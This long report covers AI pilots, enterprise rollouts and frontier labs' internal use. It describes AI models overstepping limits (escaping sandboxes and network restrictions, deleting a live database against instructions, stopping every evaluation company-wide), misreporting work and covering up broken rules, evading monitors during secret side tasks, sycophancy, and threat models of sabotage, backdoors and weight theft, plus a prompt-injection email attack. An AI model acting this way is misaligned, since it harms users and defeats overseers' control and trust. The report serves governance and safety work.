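In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had given good results in a small-scale ChatGPT trial before launch. The update proved *sycophantic*. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each check had found beforehand.

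The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

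The numbers were favourable but testers felt vaguely uneasy about the model. OpenAI trusted the numbers and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completing it on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More users in the A/B test probably wouldn't have helped detect the sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the new model in the A/B test partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that was too eager to please would do well because of that fault.

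The quick rollout also left little time to learn from early users. OpenAI went from its first users to all of them in about a day, and took roughly two more days to recognise the problem. If it had paused at 5% of users for a week, far fewer people would have used the faulty version. OpenAI would still have needed someone to read conversations, because the ratings could have stayed high.

OpenAI can now block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. For some launches, it planned an extra "alpha" phase in which interested users would try a model early and give direct feedback.

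Volunteers for an alpha phase won't be typical users, so their ratings may be a poor guide to everyone else's. But they can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show. The insurer could learn what bothers its forty programmers with little effort by interviewing ten of them halfway through the pilot and reading a sample of their sessions. Even if the programmers used the model often and were satisfied with it, that would not show that the code was secure.

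### A quiet trial of Mythos Preview

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it ran a small pilot of the model with a few outside partners. According to Anthropic, the pilot produced no reports of serious alignment-related incidents. In internal use, however, the company had observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the customers had fewer chances than internal users to see a rare fault. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use inside the company, often by agents working with little human involvement, and a later release to a small set of customers. Anthropic didn't report how many tasks its result covers, so readers can't calculate a bound from it.

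Incidents were also detected in different ways. Anthropic searched its internal transcripts with automated monitors, but it relied on partners to report incidents, and they reported none. To report an incident, a partner has to notice it, realise that the model caused it and decide to tell Anthropic. Some faults are also so rare that almost any pilot would probably miss them. If a model covered up its own rule-breaking once in every million tasks, a pilot of 120,000 tasks would have an 89% chance of containing no case of it.

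Anthropic didn't treat the quiet trial as proof of safety, and it urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It counted the good record of its earlier models as some evidence that Mythos Preview had no dangerous hidden goals, but gave that record less weight than before because the jump in capability was unusually large. Transformer considers the argument weak and concludes that "deployment, it seems, is the safety test."

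Adopters face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the insurer's supplier replaces the model in the sixth week of the pilot, the evidence from the first five weeks is mostly about a model the insurer will never roll out. This is another reason for a contract that fixes the model version.

### The pilot that never ends

Some pilots turn into rollouts without anyone deciding they should. The insurer's forty programmers like the agent, so their manager extends the pilot by eight weeks and then by another eight. Colleagues ask to join, and soon there are 400 users. Someone connects a second repository, which contains customer records. A year later, the agent is part of everyday work, but the only approval on file covers forty people for eight weeks.

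Organisations have reasons to let this happen. A pilot often faces lighter rules, as under M-25-21, and lets them avoid an awkward decision. PilotGate could contribute to the problem, since it usually calls for extending the pilot when evidence is insufficient. Its 180-day limit on control tests helps a little, because a company that keeps extending its pilot has to keep repeating the tests.

If switching off the agent would only inconvenience forty programmers, who would go back to their old tools, the insurer is still running a pilot. If it would delay releases across the company, the insurer has a broad internal deployment, whatever name it uses, and needs the testing and approval that go with one.

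The best protection is an end date on which access stops unless someone acts. The insurer should schedule its decision about two weeks earlier, so that programmers don't lose a useful tool just because a committee hasn't met. It should extend the pilot only if more time would answer an open question. For example, having run only 20 of the 59 seeded attempts is a good reason to add three weeks. If the reason for an extension is that people find the tool useful, the insurer should decide about the rollout now.

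Any change to the limits should also need approval before it takes effect. Adding the repository with customer records would create a new pilot, because the first one gave no evidence about those records. If the insurer stops the pilot, the code the agent wrote will still be in the repository. Someone should label that code from the first day so programmers can find and check it later.

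## Rolling a model out across an organisation that did not build it

The insurer's pilot has gone well, and the head of engineering wants to give the coding agent to all 2,000 programmers. Communications staff now want the same model to help with letters, the personnel department wants it to sort job applications, and the operations team wants it as an agent that can repair live systems. The insurer didn't train the model and can't easily change how it behaves, so it has to manage the risk mainly through permissions, procedures and staff.

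### What changes when use becomes routine

People check an agent's work less carefully as they get used to it. During the pilot, a programmer reads the agent's changes partly because finding mistakes is the point of a pilot. After six months of mostly good changes, she expects the next one to be good too. At 20 tasks a day, spending five minutes reading each change carefully would take her 100 minutes, the same as in the pilot, but her manager now sets deadlines on the assumption that the agent saves time. The tendency to trust an automated system too much is called *automation bias*. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that a good past record makes it worse.

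The data become more sensitive because routine work at an insurer involves customers' details. An agent with a lasting memory may also store a customer's details in one session and reveal them in another.

The agent usually gets more power to act. IMDA separates an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, how far it decides for itself what to do. An agent that searches every file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. After a rollout, staff will push to expand both, because missing permissions and waits for approval slow their work. Departments also start creating their own agents, and soon nobody has a full list of them.

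Finally, the insurer comes to depend on its supplier. If the service failed during the pilot, forty programmers would go back to their old tools for a day, but a year later the same failure could stop letters to customers. Outsiders also struggle to see what a supplier's agent does with the data it receives. IMDA advises adopters to ask for records of the agent's actions and for narrowly limited access keys. If the supplier can't provide them, the adopter can keep sensitive data away from the agent or look for another product.

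### Approving a use instead of a model

The same model could power all three of the new tools, but the tools fail in different ways.

| | Writing assistant | Tool that ranks job applicants | Agent that changes live software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical serious failure | A false statement in a letter | Unfair rejection of qualified people | An outage or lost data |
| Who is likely to notice | The author or the recipient | Almost nobody | Customers, often within minutes |
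| Can the insurer undo it? | Yes, until someone sends the letter | Rarely, once another person has the job | Only with a working backup |
| Most useful test | Fact-checking a sample of drafts | Comparing results across groups of applicants | Attempting forbidden actions on a copy of the live system |
| Main control | The author reads the draft | Independent human review and a right to appeal | Narrow permissions, with approval for destructive actions |

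Good results for one tool reveal very little about the others. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and the ranking tool shortlists 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The women's selection rate is 70% of the men's, and a traditional American rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The difference might have an innocent explanation, but nobody would notice it by reading a single application or checking a thousand letters for errors. A security test would not reveal it either, because the tool only needs permission to read CVs.

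A single approval for "the model" would therefore be too strict for the letters or too loose for the live systems. A large company may have hundreds of uses and can't hold a committee meeting about each, but it can group similar ones for approval. The US budget office's Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to streamline approvals for uses that have closely related settings and similar risks. The insurer could approve letters, meeting notes and internal announcements together.

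The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. According to IMDA, the lowest levels get a quick review, the middle levels an impact assessment, and the highest levels a review by the company's technical architects. MSD is also building software that blocks forbidden actions as they happen, and it won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. MSD assigns levels based on data and human oversight as well as permissions. A company that looked only at how independently a tool acts would make a bad mistake with the applicant-ranking tool, giving it only the quick review because all it does is produce a list.

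Staff may also use an approved tool for tasks it wasn't approved for. A recruiter with 200 CVs and an approved writing assistant may well paste in the CVs and ask for the best ten. The software and its permissions haven't changed, but the insurer now has an applicant-ranking tool that nobody has tested. Approvals should therefore name the obvious forbidden uses as well as the permitted ones. In the EU, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose, as the recruiter's request could, can take on the legal duties of the system's provider, which are much heavier than a user's.

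### The British government's Copilot trial

Britain's Government Digital Service ran one of the largest public-sector trials of an AI office assistant. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises text in programs such as Word and Outlook. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% didn't want to go back to working without it. Ministers cited the results as a reason to use AI more widely in government.

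The trial was large, but its main figure came from staff estimates of the time they had saved. People who like a tool may overestimate its benefits, and a drafter's estimate leaves out the time colleagues spend reading longer documents or correcting errors. The service also didn't randomly choose which staff got Copilot.

A smaller study at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved by Copilot had made the department more productive. The department handed out 1,000 licences over much the same period and also watched some staff carry out set tasks. Most users were satisfied, and Copilot sped up some writing tasks, but users analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without it.

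Together, the two studies support offering the assistant to staff who write a lot, but they give little support to buying it for everyone. Despite its size, the 20,000-person trial provides no evidence about using AI to rank job applicants or change live software.

### The controls, and the failure each prevents

*Access by role* stops people from using an assistant to get round existing restrictions. A claims handler who can't open the salary file shouldn't be able to learn its contents by asking the assistant. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule isn't enough if the company's file permissions are too broad. Many companies have old shared folders that everyone can open but nobody does, and an assistant that searches everything will find them. The insurer should clean up those folders before the rollout.

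Each agent also needs its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department and listed in a central register. If the agent uses a programmer's account, the insurer can't tell afterwards whether the programmer or the agent deleted a file. IMDA acknowledges that today's identity systems don't work well for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

*Separate permissions to read, write and execute* limit the ways a mistake can do damage. An agent that can read may leak information, one that can write may corrupt records, and one that can execute commands may start a payment or release faulty software. An agent that only diagnoses faults needs just read access to logs.

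The insurer should enforce these permissions in software instead of relying on instructions to the model. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions. It recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

*Human approval of irreversible actions* prevents damage that nobody can repair. IMDA's examples include permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. The insurer's 2,000 programmers will give the agent 40,000 tasks a day. If every action needed approval and each task produced several requests, people would click "yes" without reading them.

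Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA's case study:

- The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve.
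- People handle the last 10%, including security changes and releases of live software.

Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate. It also wrongly treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An action is reversible only if the organisation can also undo what other people do because of it. Attackers often pose as employees who have forgotten their passwords, and although the company can cancel a wrongful reset, it can't recover the files that an impostor copied in the meantime. A review every two weeks could come thirteen days too late to stop the copying.

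Approvers need checking as well. IMDA suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. This monitoring can help identify an engineer who approves changes without reviewing them, for example 300 in a row at four seconds each.

*Protection against instructions hidden in documents* prevents outsiders from taking control of an agent through the material it reads. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. Filters catch some of these attacks, but in their evaluation of GLM-5.2, government testers hijacked every model they tried once they had developed new attacks. The insurer should therefore assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit the damage it could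 do.

An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities greatly reduces the risk of a leak. The insurer could let one agent read incoming emails and another work with customer records, and allow them to exchange only a fixed form. IMDA also recommends *taint tracing*, which means mapping every route that untrusted material can take through a system. MSD restricts agents inside purchased software to that software by default, so a hijacked sales tool can't reach the company's research files.

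*Logs* let the organisation find out what happened and who else was affected. They should record every use of a tool, the agent's identity and the person it was acting for. A conversation transcript alone isn't enough, because a model can describe an action inaccurately. Detailed logs will contain customer data, so the insurer has to restrict who can read them.

*Staff training* mainly prevents misunderstandings about what a tool can do, and it can't make up for an impossible workload. Before they use an agent, staff should know which data it can see, which actions it can take and which checks remain their job. IMDA also wants employees to maintain their basic professional skills. A programmer who no longer reads code fluently can't review an agent's changes and will be little help when the service is down.

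*A way to report faults* lets the organisation see patterns that no individual can. The insurer should expect 160 password leaks in the first eight weeks after the rollout. If the programmers noticed every one, about 154 of them would see at least one leak, but only about six would see two. Nearly all of them would reasonably dismiss the leak as a fluke. With a single place to report faults, and someone who reads the reports each day, the insurer could spot the problem in the first week.

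*A way to switch the agent off* limits the harm once someone has spotted it. Closing the chat window may leave the agent running in the background, so the insurer has to be able to cancel its access keys, stop its running tasks and find any scheduled jobs it has created. Staff should practise this. They also need another way to do the work in the meantime, because managers will hesitate to switch off an agent that the company can't manage without.

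### Three failures in live use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between test databases and live ones. The agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction because it still had write access to the live database, and the missing control was a restriction on that access.

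The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it chose to delete the environment and recreate it. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers in part of mainland China used to track their costs. Amazon built Kiro itself, so it wasn't a typical adopter.

Amazon blamed human error rather than AI because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because limiting permissions is how an organisation protects itself against an agent's bad decisions. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems.

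In the third case, attackers stole an agent's access tokens, which are digital keys, although the agent itself did not malfunction. Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft, talks to visitors on the websites of Salesloft's customers. To do this, it held tokens for those customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing sales and support records. The attackers used the tokens to copy data between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations, and the victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Zscaler.

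Drift's customers could have limited the damage from the theft at Salesloft, though they couldn't have prevented it. A token that could read only the records the chat agent needed would have been much less useful to the attackers, and an alert for bulk downloads could have revealed the copying within hours. Some customers had also left passwords in their support records, which gave the attackers a way into other systems.

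Better permissions would have prevented or reduced the harm in all three cases. That doesn't prove permissions are always the most important control, because deleted databases and mass thefts are more likely to make the news than other failures. A tool that ranks older applicants lower could run for years without anyone reporting it.

### What the rules ask of adopters

The EU AI Act uses *deployer* for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Most of a deployer's duties concern "high-risk" systems, and these include systems for recruiting and selecting staff. The insurer would have to:

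- use the ranking tool according to the provider's instructions
- give competent, trained people the authority to oversee it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and tell applicants that it is using one to help decide about them

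Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. Private companies generally don't have to, with exceptions that include pricing life and health insurance. So the insurer would have to do an assessment before using a model to help price customers' health cover, but not before using one on job applicants.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for recruitment and the other listed uses as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design, so employers have some incentive to buy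 early.

The amendments also added two bans that start on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they cover the supply and use of systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. An adopter that gives its staff an image generator should therefore check it now.

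M-25-21 already requires US federal agencies to judge each use of AI separately. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions about federal employment, including screening applicants. Besides the tests, impact assessment and monitoring that a pilot can partly avoid, a high-impact use needs trained operators, suitable human oversight, a way for users and the public to give feedback and, where appropriate, human review for people who want to appeal. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace these practices to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which shaped both the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda.

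Two of the memorandum's requirements would be useful to any adopter. An agency that can't see a supplier's model or code must still test the system, for example by sending it questions and studying the answers. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must also review the impact assessment. A named person then receives the reviewer's criticisms before signing to accept the risk, so that person can't easily claim ignorance later.

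The memorandum is less clear about human review. Vought writes that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. This is hard to reconcile with the federal personnel office's advice that applicant-screening tools are generally not high-impact when an official conducts an independent review. An agency that wants to rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary.

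NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024, is voluntary. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false statements, leaks of private data and excessive trust by users, and suggests more than 200 actions in response. Adopters may find its advice on suppliers most useful. It recommends planning for failures of third-party systems and accepts a return to manual work as a fallback. But NIST wrote it before agents with access to live systems were common in offices, and it gives much less guidance on permissions than IMDA's framework.

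Singapore has separate documents for finance and for agents. On 7 October 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks and set a risk appetite, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them, so a Singapore bank in the position of Drift's customers could not put all the blame on Salesloft.

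The guidelines take effect in two steps. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the deadline for oversight and risk-management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle and for staff capability. The order makes sense, since a bank has to know which AI it uses before it can control it. But a bank could meet the first deadline with good policies and a complete list of its tools while its agents went another year without adequate tests. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

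IMDA's framework already covers agents in every industry, but it is voluntary. It advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them. The insurer could do this by giving the coding agent to 200 programmers, then 800, then all 2,000, and checking the fault reports before each expansion.

The table applies these rules to the three tools. It assumes an adopter of the kind that each rule covers.

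| Rule | Force and timing | Writing assistant | Tool that ranks job applicants | Agent that changes live software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Few duties, mainly disclosure of some AI-generated content | High-risk | Usually not high-risk, unless it is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| M-25-21 | Binds US federal agencies now | Rarely high-impact | Presumed high-impact if a principal basis for the decision | Depends on what the software controls |
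| NIST *Generative AI Profile* | Voluntary | Covered | Covered if it uses generative AI | Covered, but with little on permissions |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 and October 2028 | Covered, with lighter controls | Covered, with controls in proportion to risk | Covered; more guidance on agents possible |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Outside its focus unless it can act | Outside its focus unless it is an agent | Its main subject |

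The two binding rules protect job applicants much better than they protect live systems, because they mainly cover decisions about people. Deleting an ordinary company's database isn't such a decision. Other laws may apply after an agent does that damage, for instance if customers' personal data leak, but they don't specify which commands the agent may run. The insurer therefore has to write the strictest approval itself for that agent, and the operations team that wants the agent shouldn't be the only one to sign it.

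## Internal use at the companies that build frontier models

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. At that point, Anthropic had results only from its own tests, and its engineers were about to use the model on the systems that train and check its successors. During 2026, researchers and company leaders argued publicly about how much testing should happen before a company's staff first use a model, and how long that testing should take.

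### Risks that don't need a public release

A model can cause serious harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Someone could steal it, an insider could misuse it, or it could act on its own against the company's wishes.

A thief can steal a model before its release by copying the weights, which exist from the start of training. Testing shows a company how dangerous its model is, which helps it decide how well to guard the weights. A test just before release may come long after the weights became worth stealing, so METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones earlier.

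Insiders can sometimes do more with a model than customers can, because internal tools may have fewer restrictions. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, developers should restrict everyone's ability to bypass the rules on internal use, "up to and including the company's CEO".

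The model itself is the third source of risk. In its risk analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered six things that a misaligned model might do inside the company:

- do deliberately poor work across safety research in general
- sabotage particular safety projects
- hide backdoors in code for a later misaligned model to use
- poison the training data of later models
- copy its own weights out of the company and run independently
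- keep running inside the company without authorisation

The insurer's coding agent has no opportunity to do most of these things, because the insurer doesn't study AI safety or train new models. Mythos Preview did, because it worked extensively as an autonomous agent on research, model training and security, although it couldn't change who had access to what. Anthropic therefore couldn't dismiss any of the six risks on the grounds that the model's permissions were limited. It had to rely on evidence that the model wouldn't try these things, or that monitoring and security would stop it.

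Late discovery matters because much of this damage would be hard to undo. If a company finds in the sixth week that its model has been hiding flaws in code, it has to recheck six weeks of work, any training data the model produced, and any model trained on that data. The company may also never find out. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, mostly without monitoring them.

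*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, makes a more speculative argument. A model in internal use helps build the next model, whose goals may depend on the current model's goals. If a misaligned model automates AI research, it could shape a much more powerful successor, and by the time that successor is ready for release it may be too late to intervene. Delaying only the public release also widens the gap between the models a company has and the ones outsiders can study. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

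The author doesn't think models like Mythos Preview are anywhere near this point, and tentatively believes Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training. For today's models, the ordinary problems of theft, misuse and bad code are a stronger reason to test before internal use.

### The case for starting sooner

Developers learn a lot about a model by using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. In one case it spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted its work to an outside website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

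OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It also concluded that checking each action separately isn't enough for a model that works for hours or days, because the aim of a long series of actions may not be visible in any one of them.

So some faults appear only in use. But OpenAI had limited the model's internal use and could withdraw it, so these faults appeared during what was effectively a pilot. If OpenAI had given the model to the whole company on the first day, it would probably have found the same faults with many more agents running.

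Waiting also slows people down, including those who work on safety. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview to work on its deployment safeguards as well as on research and training. A company that waits alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic gives this risk as its reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

Staff can keep using the previous model while the new one is tested, so how much a delay matters depends on how much better the new model is. If it is only slightly better, a two-week delay matters little. After a big jump in ability, the delay matters more, but so does testing, because the good record of earlier models is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave.

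The AI Futures Notes essay concedes that internal use might help a company judge whether its model is aligned, but favors starting with lower-stakes work than AI research.

### A day of tests for Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could then work in coding tools that let an agent act without asking permission each time. In early 2026, tests showed Mythos Preview was improving unusually fast. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model could damage its internal systems, and for the first time it kept a model off those systems for a 24-hour review.

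During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a network) ran about a dozen light checks in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another model invents situations and looks for bad behaviour
- a second audit in which researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to recognise a test
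- tests of its ability to evade safeguards, and of whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
- the replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security staff to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

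The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it.

Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It could also do much more reasoning without writing it down, so its written reasoning was a less complete record of what it was doing. It sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. The team still recommended going ahead, and research leaders lifted the block.

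### What internal use revealed

Anthropic later reported a few dozen significant incidents from internal use of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop an evaluation that was no longer useful, and it stopped every similar evaluation running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website while preparing code for a colleague. Earlier versions also searched for passwords and access keys that nobody had given them, and in a few cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule.

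Anthropic believes that the model was using unacceptable means to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. The most severe incidents all involved early versions. Later training greatly reduced the problem but didn't completely remove it.

Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't known how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. The 24-hour review hadn't caught the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only through later monitored use. The company still thought the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models.

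Automated monitors searched records of the model's work afterwards and measured how often they found each kind of behaviour. The last column of the table gives the sample size, calculated with the rule of three, that would have a 95% chance of including at least one case if the true rate equalled the upper limit.

| Behaviour | Rate that monitors found | Sample needed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
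| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | 30,000 completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably wanted | Under 0.01% of completions | 30,000 completions |
| Clearly dishonest actions | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million completions |
| Sending data outside without authorisation | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million completions |
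| Clearly covering up a broken rule | Under one in a million coding transcripts | 3 million transcripts |

The percentages make the first two faults look rarer than they may be in practice. A completion is usually a single response from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds in one long task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get round a restriction, about 2% of tasks will contain one. Attempts probably cluster in tasks where something blocks the agent, so the share of tasks affected could be lower than 2%. Monitors can also miss cases, which would make all the real rates higher.

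Anthropic found no clear case in which the final version was dishonest or covered up its actions. Unauthorised transfers continued, typically when the model used an outside service to show confidential information to an employee. The transfers showed no sign of malicious intent, and Anthropic added filters to stop them.

In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions to reach the internet, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case that Anthropic saw, it used the connection only to complete its task. Staff had noticed similar behaviour during training and found it somewhat worrying, but they couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work.

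Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. The model was more capable, so people gave it harder tasks and wider permissions and watched it less closely, and its rare mistakes did more damage. A test that measures only how often a model misbehaves would have missed these risks and ranked it as safer than its predecessor.

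### Whether more time would have helped

Anthropic gave several reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour. An automated auditor can't easily simulate a very long working session, and the behaviour is so rare that testers need a great many sessions to find it. A small group of testers can't produce the variety of work that a whole company does. The team also had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

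More time would fix the last problem and reduce the shortage of sessions. But a day should have been enough to collect a sample of the right size for the most common faults, since a company with Anthropic's computing power can generate 30,000 completions in far less time. Anthropic needed completions from realistic long tasks in which something blocked the agent, and it didn't have enough of them. Replaying real prompts was a good idea, but it had the usual weakness of shadow runs with agents.

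For the rarest faults, even three months might be too short. A small test group would have to run more than 33,000 coding sessions a day for 90 days to reach three million. Testers are more likely to find these faults if they create situations that give the model a reason to hide something. But a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model considered whether it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

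Anthropic is investing in rehearsals on earlier model versions and in tests that run inside the tools its engineers use. These should help more than repeating the same dozen checks for longer. Anthropic also needs monitoring and narrow permissions after the review, because no feasible test would reliably find a one-in-a-million fault.

Outside testers generally get longer than a day. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of them testing it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Those tests cover more subjects than Anthropic's review did, but 24 hours still seems short even by the industry's standards.

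### What company policies require

Companies mostly set their own rules for internal models, though the law requires some reports. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, counted twelve companies that had published one.

Anthropic's Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is mainly a promise to publish. Every three to six months, the company issues a *Risk Report* on its models and safeguards. The report must cover all its public models, but an internal model only if Anthropic has determined two things:

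1. The model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or from automated research.
2. Those risks significantly exceed the ones posed by models in an earlier Risk Report.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover, at a minimum, any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also review how Anthropic decided to start using that model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

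These rules have two notable gaps. First, an internal model's chemical and biological risks don't count towards either test. If a new model's only new danger were that it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish anything about it until release, although a thief could misuse it just as badly before then. Second, the rules don't require any testing before internal use. Anthropic described the 24-hour review as a practice in its system card for Mythos Preview, but Version 3.4 doesn't mention it.

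Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their internal models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It suggests code review, limits on what each model can access, monitoring, and evidence about how the model tends to behave. Anthropic commits to describing its own models and monitoring in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the stricter industry recommendation but does not commit to doing so.

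Google DeepMind's policy comes closer to a gate. The company already reviewed a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing models that reached certain capability levels. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability levels for AI research. A model below those levels wouldn't need a review but could still cause incidents like the ones at Anthropic.

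The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to agents that only staff use if they are a substantial advance on existing agents. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". A capability rating alone isn't enough to decide who may use a model internally. For example, OpenAI paused access to the long-running model because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a new rating.

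Meta promises to assess internal use regularly. These assessments can catch risks that grow slowly as staff give a model more permissions, which a single test before first use would miss. But if the assessments were quarterly, a dangerous model could be in use for up to three months before being assessed.

### Did Anthropic publish its analysis on time?

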